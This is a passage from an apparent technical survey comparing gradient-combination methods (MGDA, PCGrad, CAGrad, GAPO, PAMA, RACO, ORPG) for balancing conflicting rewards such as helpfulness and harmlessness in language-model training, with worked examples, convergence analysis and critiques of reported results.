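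$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i^{\top} g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j.$$

In the example, g₁ becomes (1.92, 1.44) and g₂ becomes (0, 0.8). Their sum, (1.92, 2.24), gives gains of 5.76 for reward 1 and 0.64 for reward 2. Each altered gradient is perpendicular to the other original gradient, so it has no first-order effect on the other reward. The gain in reward i is therefore ‖g_i‖²(1 − cos²φ), which is positive unless the two gradients are exactly opposite.

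PCGrad alters both gradients, which matters because altering only one can still lower a reward. Cho and colleagues use a simpler version that alters only one, chosen at random. In the example, altering only g₂ gives (3, 0.8), which lowers reward 2 even faster than the average does.

The part that PCGrad removes from a gradient is |cos φ| times as long as the gradient. At a cosine of −0.01, that is only 1% of the gradient's length, so the update is almost the same as the plain sum of the gradients.

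With three or more rewards, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others one at a time, in random order. This may not remove every conflict. If g₂ and g₃ conflict, projecting g₁ against g₂ and then against g₃ can bring back some of g₁'s conflict with g₂.

### CAGrad: staying near the average

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, introduced CAGrad. It starts from the average gradient g₀ and searches a ball around it for the update with the best worst-case gain:

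$$\max_{d}\; \min_i\; g_i^{\top} d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

The constant c, normally between 0 and 1, sets the size of the ball. At c = 0 the update is just the average, and as c becomes very large its direction approaches MGDA's. A direct search would have as many dimensions as the model has parameters, but the solution always has the form

$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|}, \qquad g_w = \sum_i w_i g_i,$$

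where the w_i are non-negative, sum to one and minimise g_w·g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖g_w‖. CAGrad therefore has to find only one number per reward.

Reward 2 has the lower gain in the example, so for moderate values of c the whole correction goes towards g₂. With c = 0.5, the update is (0.82, 0.91), with gains of 2.46 and 0.23. With c = 0.2, the update is (1.05, 0.60), and reward 2 has a gain of −0.15. This smaller ball contains no update that improves both rewards, so CAGrad returns the one that reduces reward 2 the least. In this example, both rewards improve only if c is above about 0.32.

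The updates differ in length, so the last column of this table gives the gains for a step of length 1:

| Rule | Share on g₁ | Update | Gains | Gains at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | (1.20, 0.40) | 3.60, −0.40 | 2.85, −0.32 |
| MGDA | 0.21 | (0.14, 0.64) | 0.42, 0.42 | 0.65, 0.65 |
| PCGrad | 0.30 | (1.92, 2.24) | 5.76, 0.64 | 1.95, 0.22 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 0.31 | (0.82, 0.91) | 2.46, 0.23 | 2.01, 0.19 |

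All of these updates are weighted sums of the two gradients. Unlike ordinary weighted-sum training, the three rules choose new weights at every step. At this point in training, any fixed weight on g₁ between 0.17 and 0.36 would also improve both rewards, but a developer wouldn't know that range in advance, and it moves as the model changes.

The optimizer can reduce the differences between the rules. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, divides each coordinate of the update by a running estimate of its size, so its first step keeps the sign of each coordinate but moves every parameter by about the same amount. All four updates in the table have two positive coordinates, so Adam's first step would be the same for all of them and would improve both rewards. Later steps differ, but the guarantee that a small step improves every reward holds only for plain gradient steps.

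### What does convergence guarantee?

If MGDA's shortest combination of the reward gradients is not zero, a small enough step along it improves every reward. If it is zero, the model is Pareto stationary and MGDA stops. With smooth objectives, exact gradients and suitable step sizes, MGDA converges to a Pareto stationary point.

The main theorem for PCGrad covers two tasks with convex losses. If the gradient of the summed loss changes at a rate of at most L, and the step size is at most 1/L, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the two tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Yu and colleagues consider the second outcome unlikely in practice, because gradients estimated from small batches rarely do.

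"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" also proves that a single PCGrad step can reach a lower loss than an ordinary gradient step, under conditions that match the three causes of damage. But those conditions require a step size of at least 2/L, twice the largest that the convergence theorem allows, so the two results never apply to the same step. The second result is best read as showing that PCGrad can do better when the learning rate is too high for ordinary gradient descent.

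CAGrad has a stronger guarantee. Let J₀ be the average of the rewards, J₀* its upper bound and η the step size. For c below 1 and small enough steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \|\nabla J_0(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2\,\big(J_0^{*} - J_0(\theta_0)\big)}{\eta\,(1 - c^2)}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't grow with the number of steps, so the gradient of the average must shrink towards zero. CAGrad therefore approaches the same kind of point as ordinary training on the average reward, though perhaps by a better route. A larger c weakens the bound, which is about five times as large at c = 0.9 as at c = 0.

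None of these results guarantees a Pareto-optimal policy. All three rules would barely update the policy that almost always answers "What?", because it is nearly stationary. Convex losses would rule out most cases like this, but a language model's objectives are not convex in its parameters.

The user doesn't choose where MGDA or PCGrad stops. Consider a model with one parameter θ and two rewards, −(θ − 1)² and −(θ + 1)². Every value of θ from −1 to 1 is Pareto optimal. If MGDA starts at θ = 2, it moves down to 1 and stops. This is the best point for reward 1 and the worst of the Pareto-optimal points for reward 2. If it starts at −2, it stops at −1, and if it starts at 0.5, it doesn't move. Training on the average reward ends at 0 from any of these starting points, and so does CAGrad with c below 1.

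Liu and colleagues saw this behavior in experiments comparing CAGrad with other methods. On a two-parameter test problem with five starting points, MGDA and PCGrad ended at different Pareto stationary points depending on where they started. Ordinary gradient descent with Adam got stuck before reaching the Pareto set in two of the five runs. In another experiment, they trained an image classifier on one main task and two auxiliary tasks, with 500 labeled images. A weighted sum of the losses gave an accuracy of 67.1%, CAGrad 68.3% and MGDA only 49.3%, because MGDA neglected the main task.

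CAGrad can take preferences into account if a weighted sum replaces the average at the center of the ball. Liu and colleagues mention this option, and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for language models. Each training run still produces one policy, so a developer who wants a whole front needs many runs or some other way to spread the policies out.

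Wherever MGDA stops, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so the point is a stationary point of the weighted sum of rewards with the same weights. It may be a maximum of that sum, but it may also be a saddle point or a minimum, which weighted-sum training would normally leave. MGDA can therefore stop in a dent of the front that a weighted sum would miss.

The guarantee for MGDA also assumes exact gradients, whereas training estimates them from batches. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) cites work from 2022 showing that MGDA can fail to converge with estimated gradients. For example, suppose a model has one parameter and the true gradient of both rewards is 1, but each gradient is estimated from a separate batch. The estimate is 11 in a fifth of batches and −1.5 in the rest, which averages to 1. When the two estimates have opposite signs, their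 shortest combination is zero, so MGDA makes no update. Both are positive 4% of the time, giving an update of 11, and both are negative 64% of the time, giving −1.5. The average update is therefore −0.52, which lowers both rewards, whereas a plain average of the two estimates would give an average update of 1 and raise both. Scoring the same responses with both reward models should reduce this problem, because the errors in the two estimates are then partly correlated.

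### The dispute over tuned weighted sums

MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad became popular in multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, such as labeling the objects in a street scene and estimating their distance. In early experiments on ten simulated robot tasks, Liu and colleagues reported success rates of 49% for a standard algorithm, 72% for PCGrad and 83% for CAGrad. Two papers from 2022 argued that gains like these came largely from weak baselines.

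Kurin and colleagues tested the simplest alternative, adding up the task losses without weights. They compared it with MGDA, PCGrad and several other methods on three image datasets and on sets of 10 and 50 robot tasks. They trained the sum with standard techniques from single-task learning, using regularization and early stopping for images, and a larger store of past experience and better reward normalization for robots. They also chose models on validation data and reported results on test data, whereas several earlier papers had reported validation results.

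No method consistently beat optimizing the sum of the objectives. On the 50 robot tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference wasn't significant, and a PCGrad run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the sum. On a face dataset with 40 tasks, PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the sum.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialized methods work as regularizers. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at points where the summed loss could still fall, which limits overfitting much as early stopping does. When they removed the other regularization on the face dataset, the specialized methods overfit later than training on the summed loss, but stopping that training early gave comparable results. They present this as only a partial explanation and don't rule out settings in which training on the summed loss does worse.

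In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) looked at the whole front. They trained small models to translate English into French and a second language (Chinese, German or Romanian). For each pair of target languages, they drew the front of the weighted sum by varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and trying six learning rates at each share. They ran MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods with the same batch size and number of steps, and tuned their learning rates too.

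The specialized methods reached the same front as the weighted sums but did not improve on it. In most runs, the task weights they chose barely changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weighting. They did worse with Romanian, which had far less data than French. Weighted sums with a split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results for both languages, while the specialized methods stayed close to equal weights.

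Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. With a weighted sum, that time could instead be used to train a model four times as deep, which improved results on both languages.

The two papers agree that the specialized methods are unnecessary, but for different reasons. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights are sufficient with enough regularization. Xin and colleagues found that good task weights mattered a lot on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes where one loss is about ten times the other. They also doubt, based on their Romanian results, that the specialized methods regularize well.

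Xin and colleagues found that trying only three learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. On the face dataset, earlier papers reported average errors for MGDA ranging from 8.25% to 10.82%. Repeating a run with several seeds therefore does little to show that a new method is better if the methods it is compared with were poorly tuned.

The best reply is that tuning also takes compute. Each front in the translation experiments took 54 training runs, and Xin and colleagues call such a search prohibitively expensive. MGDA needed runs at only six learning rates, but each step took 2.4 times as long, so the total compute was equivalent to about 14 of those training runs. The saving is worthwhile for a developer who will accept whichever trade-off MGDA finds, but not for one who wants to choose from the front. Hu and colleagues gave a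 more theoretical reply by proving that some small networks have Pareto-optimal solutions that no weighted sum can find.

Later work has mostly tried to make good task weights easier to find. *AutoScale* compared methods with separate networks trained for each task. On a driving dataset, the best of 20 sets of fixed weights did 0.4% better than the separate networks on average, while equal weights did 1.1% worse and MGDA 5.6% worse. On Cityscapes, the best fixed weights did 1.4% better and equal weights 10.6% worse, which supports Xin and colleagues on the need to tune them. (Picking the best of 20 trials does flatter the fixed weights somewhat.)

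With good task weights, the tasks' gradients tended to have similar lengths. The cosine between the gradients, which PCGrad responds to, didn't distinguish good weights from bad ones. *AutoScale* therefore uses separate gradients only in the first part of training, to find suitable weights, and then keeps those weights fixed. *SIMS* (2026) also combines the losses into a single objective, to avoid the compute and memory that separate gradients need.

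These experiments are only indirect evidence about conflicting reward models. The two translation tasks, like the tasks that Hu and colleagues studied, compete for the capacity of a small network, and a larger network did better on both. But helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict in a network of any size. Xin and colleagues leave reinforcement learning as an open question. Kurin and colleagues tested it, but on robots with a separate goal for each task, not on several rewards for the same behavior.

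## Do gradient-conflict methods work on language models?

Gradient methods have beaten weighted sums in several experiments on language models, but handling conflict seems to explain little of the improvement. Most of it probably comes from other changes these methods make, such as rescaling the gradients, ignoring bad responses or defining the advantages differently.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this when two rewards count equally. If their gradients have the same length, then MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad all point in the same direction as the plain average, however strongly the gradients conflict (unless they are exactly opposite). PCGrad's update on a conflicting pair is

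$$\Big(1 - \frac{g_1^{\top} g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\Big)\, g_1 + \Big(1 - \frac{g_1^{\top} g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\Big)\, g_2,$$

and the two coefficients are equal when the lengths are. MGDA's shortest combination gives each gradient a weight of one half, and CAGrad's correction points along the average. In this case, the three rules differ from an equally weighted sum only in how they respond to unequal lengths. Conflict can matter in its own right when there are more rewards or the preference weights are unequal.

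### GAPO: MGDA on rescaled gradients

To stop MGDA from favoring the shorter gradient, GAPO, the method of Li and colleagues, divides each gradient by a power of its own length,

$$\hat g_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p}, \qquad p = 1 \text{ or } 2,$$

and then runs MGDA on the results.

With two rewards and p = 1, both rescaled gradients have length 1, so MGDA always gives each a weight of one half. For the gradients (3, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) from the previous section, GAPO's update is (0.2, 0.4), with gains of 0.6 and 0.2. The reward with the longer gradient gains three times as much, which matches the paper's theorem that each gain is proportional to the p-th power of the gradient's length.

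With p = 2, GAPO's gains are proportional to the squared gradient lengths. PCGrad's gains are too on a conflicting pair, so the two updates point in the same direction. In the example, GAPO's update is (0.14, 0.16), which is PCGrad's (1.92, 2.24) scaled down.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts, and tested it on held-out prompts from that dataset and on HH-RLHF:

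| Method | SafeRLHF helpfulness | SafeRLHF harmlessness | Average | HH-RLHF helpfulness | HH-RLHF harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.06 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | −1.12 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 3.42 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 6.50 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 6.64 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 7.70 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
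| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 7.24 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Both versions of GAPO dominate MGDA, Safe RLHF and Fast RL (which adjusts the preference weights during training) on both sets of prompts. The comparison with Safe RLHF is the least informative, because that method maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, and reducing harm below the limit doesn't improve its objective. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already came close to meeting the limit.

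On HH-RLHF, the model trained with GAPO is more helpful than the one trained on helpfulness alone. However, this test measures helpfulness and harmlessness on separate prompts, so a model never has to trade one for the other on the same prompt.

The reward models used in training also scored these tests. GPT-4o separately compared the trained models with the starting model, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 dangerous ones for harmlessness. GAPO with p = 1 did well on both and clearly beat p = 2.

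The table lacks the most important comparison, PPO on an equally weighted sum. This matters because the paper describes GAPO's update in two ways. In the main text, the update combines the rescaled gradients, but in the appendix it applies MGDA's weights to the original losses. With p = 1 those weights are one half each, so the appendix version is ordinary training on an equally weighted sum. If the code follows the appendix, GAPO's best result came from training on that sum.

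GAPO also saves memory by using only the gradients of the model's last layer to choose the update. The guarantee that both rewards improve then covers only changes to that layer, so a step that changes the whole model could still lower one of them.

### P-GAPO: a weighted sum of rescaled gradients

P-GAPO lets a developer choose preference weights λ₁ and λ₂. It has no MGDA step, and its update is

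$$\lambda_1 \frac{g_1}{\|g_1\|} + \lambda_2 \frac{g_2}{\|g_2\|}.$$

P-GAPO's update is a weighted sum of the reward gradients, with effective weights that change as the gradients grow or shrink. Multiplying a reward by 10 therefore does not change the update. However, P-GAPO does not correct for conflict between the gradients. With preference weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its update lowers the second reward whenever the cosine between the gradients is below −0.25.

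In theory, P-GAPO can fail to stop at a Pareto stationary point when the weights are unequal. Its update is the sum of two vectors with lengths λ₁ and λ₂, so it can't be shorter than the difference between them. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the update's length is at least 0.2 unless one of the gradients is zero. At a Pareto stationary point where the gradients point in opposite directions, P-GAPO therefore keeps increasing the reward with the larger weight until that reward's gradient vanishes. In the one-parameter example with rewards −(θ − 1)² and −(θ + 1)², P-GAPO ends at θ = 1 if the first reward has even slightly more weight, and at θ = −1 if the second does.

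Real training runs are too short and noisy for this. When an estimated gradient is mostly noise, its length stays roughly constant even as the true gradient shrinks. P-GAPO then behaves much like training on a fixed weighted sum of rescaled rewards, which has stopping points between the two ends.

Li and colleagues trained one P-GAPO policy for each of four helpfulness weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and did the same with MORLHF. P-GAPO mostly did better at 0.4 and 0.6, but MORLHF was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods' fronts dominate the Rewarded Soups front. Since P-GAPO is itself a weighted sum, its advantage at 0.4 and 0.6 can't come from MGDA. It may use better effective weights there, and MORLHF could match those with different preference weights.

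### PAMA: balancing advantages

Computing a full gradient for each reward takes a lot of memory. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids this with PAMA, which solves MGDA's balancing problem using advantages instead of gradients.

PAMA first sets every negative advantage to zero, so that training reinforces good responses but never directly discourages bad ones. It then uses an upper bound on the length that MGDA minimizes:

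$$\Big\| \sum_i c_i \nabla J_i \Big\|^2 \;\le\; \Big( \sum_i c_i A_i \Big)^2 \Big\| \frac{\nabla \pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \Big\|^2.$$

(PPO's clipping also sets A_i to zero once the response's probability has risen far enough.) Only the first factor depends on the coefficients c_i, which are non-negative and sum to one. The weighted average of the advantages can take any value between the smallest and the largest. None of them is negative, so its square is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest. PAMA therefore gives a response the advantage

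$$\max\big(0,\; \min_i A_i'\big),$$

where A_i′ is the original advantage on reward i. It reinforces a response only if it beats the baseline on every reward, and only by its smallest margin.

On the extortion prompt, B beats the baseline, which is the group average, by 0.15 on helpfulness and 0.05 on harmlessness. PAMA reinforces B by 0.05. It doesn't use the other three responses because each is below average on at least one reward. If the rewards are independent and each response has an even chance of beating the baseline on each one, PAMA uses a quarter of the responses when there are two rewards and about 3% when there are five.

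PAMA's pseudocode computes the advantages for each response and then applies this rule, so the coefficients can differ between responses, whereas MGDA uses one set for the whole gradient. This difference undermines the paper's proof that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point.

Leaving out the average over responses affects He and Maghsudi's derivation, though they write that it doesn't. For a single response with non-negative advantages, every reward's gradient points towards making that response more likely, so the rewards can't conflict. They conflict only when one reward favors one response and another reward favors a different one, and the proof leaves that case out.

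The conclusion is also false, because PAMA can stop at a policy that is not Pareto stationary. Suppose a policy gives three responses with equal probability, and they score (0.9, 0.4), (0.4, 0.9) and (0, 0) on two rewards. The policy averages 0.43 on each reward. Every response scores below average on at least one reward, so PAMA leaves the policy unchanged, even though moving probability from the third response to the first two would improve both rewards.

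### How well does PAMA work?

He and Maghsudi tested PAMA on three models, with longer responses as one of the goals each time. These are the average test rewards for the smallest and largest models:

| Model | Reward | MGDA-UB | MORLHF | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | Positive sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | Length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
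| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | Harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | Length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

The GPT-2 models wrote film reviews, and PAMA's lead on this task held over eight runs. But a review can easily be both long and positive, so the task involves little conflict. In a single run with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, PAMA increased both humor and length, while MORLHF increased length but hardly improved humor.

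With LLaMA-2, again in a single run, PAMA had the best harmlessness score and the worst length score. None of the three policies dominates another, although He and Maghsudi describe PAMA's result as optimizing both objectives. The rewards' different scales may explain the result. The length reward can reach 29, while the harmlessness averages lie between −0.3 and 0.5. Unless the code normalizes the advantages, the harmlessness advantage will usually be smaller than the length advantage, so PAMA would mostly train on harmlessness. A weighted sum has the opposite bias, towards length.

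He and Maghsudi's MGDA-UB baseline was unstable, with both rewards falling during training on GPT-2 XL and fluctuating on LLaMA-2. These results are weak evidence about MGDA because the baseline differs from Sener and Koltun's MGDA-UB. Their method uses gradients with respect to a network's internal representation, whereas the baseline uses the same bound as PAMA and keeps the negative advantages. When Li and colleagues ran MGDA on the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model, it improved both rewards substantially.

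The comparison suggests that removing negative advantages explains the difference in results, because PAMA and this baseline use the same balancing rule. A weighted-sum baseline without negative advantages would show whether the balancing rule is useful at all, but the paper doesn't include one.

### RACO: limiting CAGrad's correction

RACO, by Chen and colleagues, needs no reward models. It has a separate DPO loss for each objective and combines the gradients of these losses with a modified CAGrad. Let g₀ be the sum of the gradients under the developer's preference weights w_i, and p_i the weights that CAGrad would use for its correction. RACO's update is

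$$g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\, \frac{\tilde g}{\|\tilde g\|}, \qquad \tilde g = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i.$$

CAGrad protects whichever objective is doing worst, even if the developer cares little about it. Clipping limits this by capping each objective's correction weight at its preference weight. Suppose the preference weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and CAGrad chooses correction weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Clipping leaves the first at 0.3 and lowers the second to 0.2, so the second objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%.

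Clipping doesn't prevent an objective from getting more than its assigned importance, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. In this example, the second objective still has twice its intended share. If CAGrad puts the whole correction on the second objective, clipping has no effect, because RACO rescales the correction to the same length afterwards.

The paper proves that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, any limit point of RACO is a critical point of the weighted loss (a point where its gradient is zero). CAGrad has a similar guarantee for the average loss. RACO can therefore improve on ordinary training with the weighted loss only by reaching a different critical point or by converging faster.

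A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, clipping guarantees at least as large a drop in the weighted loss per step as unclipped CAGrad does. But the guaranteed drop grows as the correction turns towards g₀, and it is largest when the correction points along g₀, which is ordinary weighted training with a step 1 + c times as long.

The paper's own toy example shows this. It has two prompts on which the objectives disagree completely, and preference weights of 0.05 and 0.95. The weighted loss starts at 0.46. RACO is ahead after one step because its steps are longer, with a loss of 0.39 compared with 0.42 for ordinary gradient descent and 0.44 for CAGrad. After 100 steps, gradient descent has reached 0.20, almost exactly the minimum, while RACO is at 0.22 and CAGrad at 0.27.

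### How well does RACO work?

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with AMoPO, another method that trains directly on several preference losses, and with DPO on a weighted loss, which is RACO with c = 0. The first task was to summarize Reddit posts, with quality and brevity as the objectives. In 60% of the 92,858 training examples, people preferred the longer summary, so the quality and brevity labels disagreed.

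They measured each objective by a margin, the average of σ(log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)) over 2,000 held-out pairs, where y⁺ is the summary the objective prefers and y⁻ is the other one. RACO had the outermost front on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a quality weight of 0.8, only RACO improved both quality and brevity.

These margins can't show that RACO resolves conflicts better. If the two objectives prefer opposite summaries, the two margins are σ(z) and σ(−z), which always add up to 1. Any gain on one objective is an equal loss on the other, whichever method does the training. If 60% of the held-out pairs are like this and the rest agree, the sum of the two average margins is

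$$0.6 + 0.8\,a,$$

where a is the average margin on the pairs that agree. A model can therefore raise the sum only by learning the pairs without conflict better. CAGrad's correction might help with this, because it favors directions that improve both objectives. A longer step might help too.

The other tests score newly written responses, so they avoid this problem. RACO also had better fronts for quality against factual faithfulness, with the clearest lead at preference weights of 0.2 and 0.8. On BeaverTails, it balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other two methods on four versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. In one of the paper's examples, a user plans to sabotage someone's bicycle brakes. The AMoPO model calls this a great plan, and the RACO model tells the user not to do it.

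The win rates on BeaverTails are more mixed. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of each baseline, for four models and three sets of preference weights. RACO's win rate ranged from 43% to 79% and was below 50% in 6 of the 24 comparisons. Chen and colleagues point out that the judge put harmlessness first, while RACO often gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness.

The win rates are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which would give each one a standard error of about 5 points. If so, RACO clearly wins at least eight of the comparisons and clearly loses none. This is decent evidence that RACO works, although Chen and colleagues tuned c for each model family, to values from 0.4 to 0.8.

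In the clipping ablation, with weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for brevity, unclipped CAGrad directed much of its correction toward brevity. Clipping improved the margins on both objectives, and it helped most at weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and much less at equal weights. CAGrad differs from a weighted sum in protecting the less important objective, but it worked best when RACO limited that protection.

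### ORPG: rebalancing gradients that agree

PCGrad doesn't change two gradients that don't conflict, even if one is much longer than the other. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for this case. It computes a full gradient for each reward from that reward's own clipped policy objective. If the gradients do conflict, it uses PCGrad's projection, or a one-sided version that leaves the more important gradient unchanged.

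If the gradients agree, ORPG starts from their sum s and tilts it slightly towards the shorter one. With u₁ and u₂ as the gradients' directions and φ as the angle between them, the steps are

$$v = \sqrt{\|g_1\|}\; u_1 + \sqrt{\|g_2\|}\; u_2, \qquad z = (1-\alpha)\, s + \alpha\, \|s\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac14 \cos\varphi.$$

ORPG then rescales z to the length of s. The square roots reduce the difference in length without removing it.

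ORPG turns the update by at most about 1.2 degrees from the plain sum, whatever the two gradients are. For the gradients (3, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the plain sum is (3.60, 0.80) and ORPG's update is (3.59, 0.86), a turn of about one degree. A weighted sum with weights of 0.48 and 0.52 would point in the same direction.

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks. One used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which count equally. The other was mathematics, with correctness as the main reward and a bonus for answers of up to 4,000 tokens. These are the averages over three runs, with GD²PO, which filters responses by their advantages, as a baseline:

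| Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Math accuracy (%) | Tokens | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD²PO | 5.17 | 6.46 | 60.26 | 1,456 | 0.513 |
| Plain sum of the gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 | 66.04 | 2,400 | 0.524 |
| Conflict projection only | 5.21 | 6.71 | 66.15 | 2,448 | 0.527 |
| Rebalancing only | 5.56 | 6.86 | 65.46 | 2,457 | 0.520 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 | 66.66 | 2,554 | 0.523 |
| CAGrad | 5.18 | 6.63 | – | – | – |

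(The hypervolume comes from cutting the same answers off at three lengths, so it describes one policy and not a front.)

On the first task, conflict projection contributes very little. Without the rebalancing step, the gradients never conflicted during the 100 training steps, so "conflict projection only" and the plain sum were the same algorithm, and the small differences between their rows are noise. With rebalancing, conflicts appeared only in the last third of training, and ORPG projected about 6.5% of updates overall. Adding projection to rebalancing raised helpfulness by 0.03 and harmlessness by 0.05, out of total gains of about 0.4 over the best baseline on each reward.

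Rebalancing accounts for nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. The plain sum already produces about half of the gain in harmlessness, probably because of how ORPG scales the advantages. GDPO and GD²PO standardize each reward separately, whereas ORPG divides both by a common scale.

It's surprising that a turn of about one degree would matter so much. Small turns in the same direction can add up over training, but the result calls for caution because training had no KL penalty on this task and the reward models used in training also scored the results. ORPG's three runs also had nearly identical average helpfulness on 512 test prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.002, compared with 0.036 for GRPO. The model may have learned a style of response that gets nearly the same high score every time. An independent judge could check this, but the paper doesn't use one.

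On mathematics, the plain sum accounts for most of ORPG's lead over ordinary GRPO. The starting model solved 65.5% of problems with 3,165 tokens on average. Ordinary GRPO shortened the answers but lowered accuracy to 60.7%, whereas the plain sum reached 66.0%. The plain sum's length advantage compares correct answers only with other correct answers, so wrong answers gain nothing from being short. This filter seems to matter far more than the way ORPG combines the gradients. ORPG adds 0.6 points of accuracy but has a slightly lower hypervolume than the plain sum.

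### Noise in gradient estimates

A method that looks for conflict has to work with estimated gradients. From N independent responses, the estimate for reward i is the average of A_i v, where v is the gradient of a response's log-probability. If the same responses serve for both rewards, the expected inner product of the two estimates is

$$\Big(1 - \frac1N\Big)\, g_1^{\top} g_2 + \frac1N\, \mathbb{E}\big[A_1 A_2\, \|v\|^2\big].$$

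The first term is the true inner product, slightly reduced. The second is a bias from noise, which is positive if responses that score well on one reward also tend to score well on the other.

In a large model, the bias can easily outweigh the true inner product. For example, suppose both true gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.5, a single response contributes a vector about 100 long to each estimate, and the two sets of contributions have a correlation of 0.3. The true inner product is −0.5, but with 512 responses the bias is about 5.9. The measured cosine is then about 0.26, so PCGrad would leave the gradients unchanged even though they conflict. If the true cosine were 0.5 and the correlation −0.3, PCGrad would project gradients that don't conflict.

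Using separate responses for each reward removes the bias but not the noise. The measured cosine is then close to zero and often has the wrong sign, so PCGrad neither hurts nor helps much.

Noise also makes the gradient estimates longer. In the example, each estimate is about 4.5 long instead of 1, so dividing by the length mostly equalizes the noise. This still helps put the rewards on a common scale, but it doesn't show which reward has more room to improve, as it is meant to in GAPO. None of the convergence proofs for these methods covers this kind of noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't apply to training on small batches, where noise also affects the clipping.

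### How much does conflict handling contribute?

The most direct estimate of what conflict projection contributes comes from Fang and colleagues' experiments, where it provided about 6% of ORPG's gain in helpfulness over the best baseline and 10% of its gain in harmlessness. On mathematics, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points when combined with rebalancing but by only 0.1 points on its own, which is within the variation between runs.

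With two rewards, GAPO with p = 1 gains nothing from conflict handling, because the angle between the gradients never affects how it weights them. PAMA handles conflict by ignoring the responses on which the rewards disagree, so its gains come from filtering. The evidence that conflict handling helps is strongest for RACO, which beat the same weighted loss without the correction on several models. However, the clipping ablation suggests that much of CAGrad's original correction was harmful when the preference weights were unequal.

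A few experiments that need little compute would answer much of this question. They would compare GAPO with PPO on an equally weighted sum of the rewards, and PAMA with a weighted sum that ignores negative advantages. They would also give RACO's baseline a learning rate up to 1 + c times as high, and ORPG's baseline fixed weights of about 0.48 and 0.52. If these simple baselines did as well, developers could skip computing separate gradients.

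## Do the two approaches teach the model different things?

In reinforcement learning, sorting methods and gradient methods can share the same form of update and differ only in how strongly they reinforce each response. For N responses sampled from the policy, and leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x).$$

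A positive coefficient c_n makes response y_n more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

A weighted sum of the advantages uses the coefficient c_n = Σ_i w_i A_n^i, where A_n^i is the response's advantage on reward i. A gradient method computes g_i, the same average with A_n^i as the coefficient, for each reward and combines them into Σ_i α_i g_i. Swapping the order of the two sums gives c_n = Σ_i α_i A_n^i. MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad therefore also use a linear function of the advantages, but they recompute its weights at every step. Dominance ranking uses a non-linear function, since c_n depends on how the response compares with the rest of its group.

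*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* proves this linearity for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Its gradient-based experiments leave out the KL penalty and practically disable clipping to preserve the linearity.

### Four responses under each rule

Suppose a policy gives four responses with equal probability, and their advantages on two rewards are a (1, 0.5), b (1.5, −1), c (−1, 1.5) and d (−1.5, −1). Response a is a compromise, b and c are specialists, and d is poor on both rewards. The rules give these coefficients:

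| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| MGDA | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.44 | −1.21 |
| Layers alone, minus the group average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
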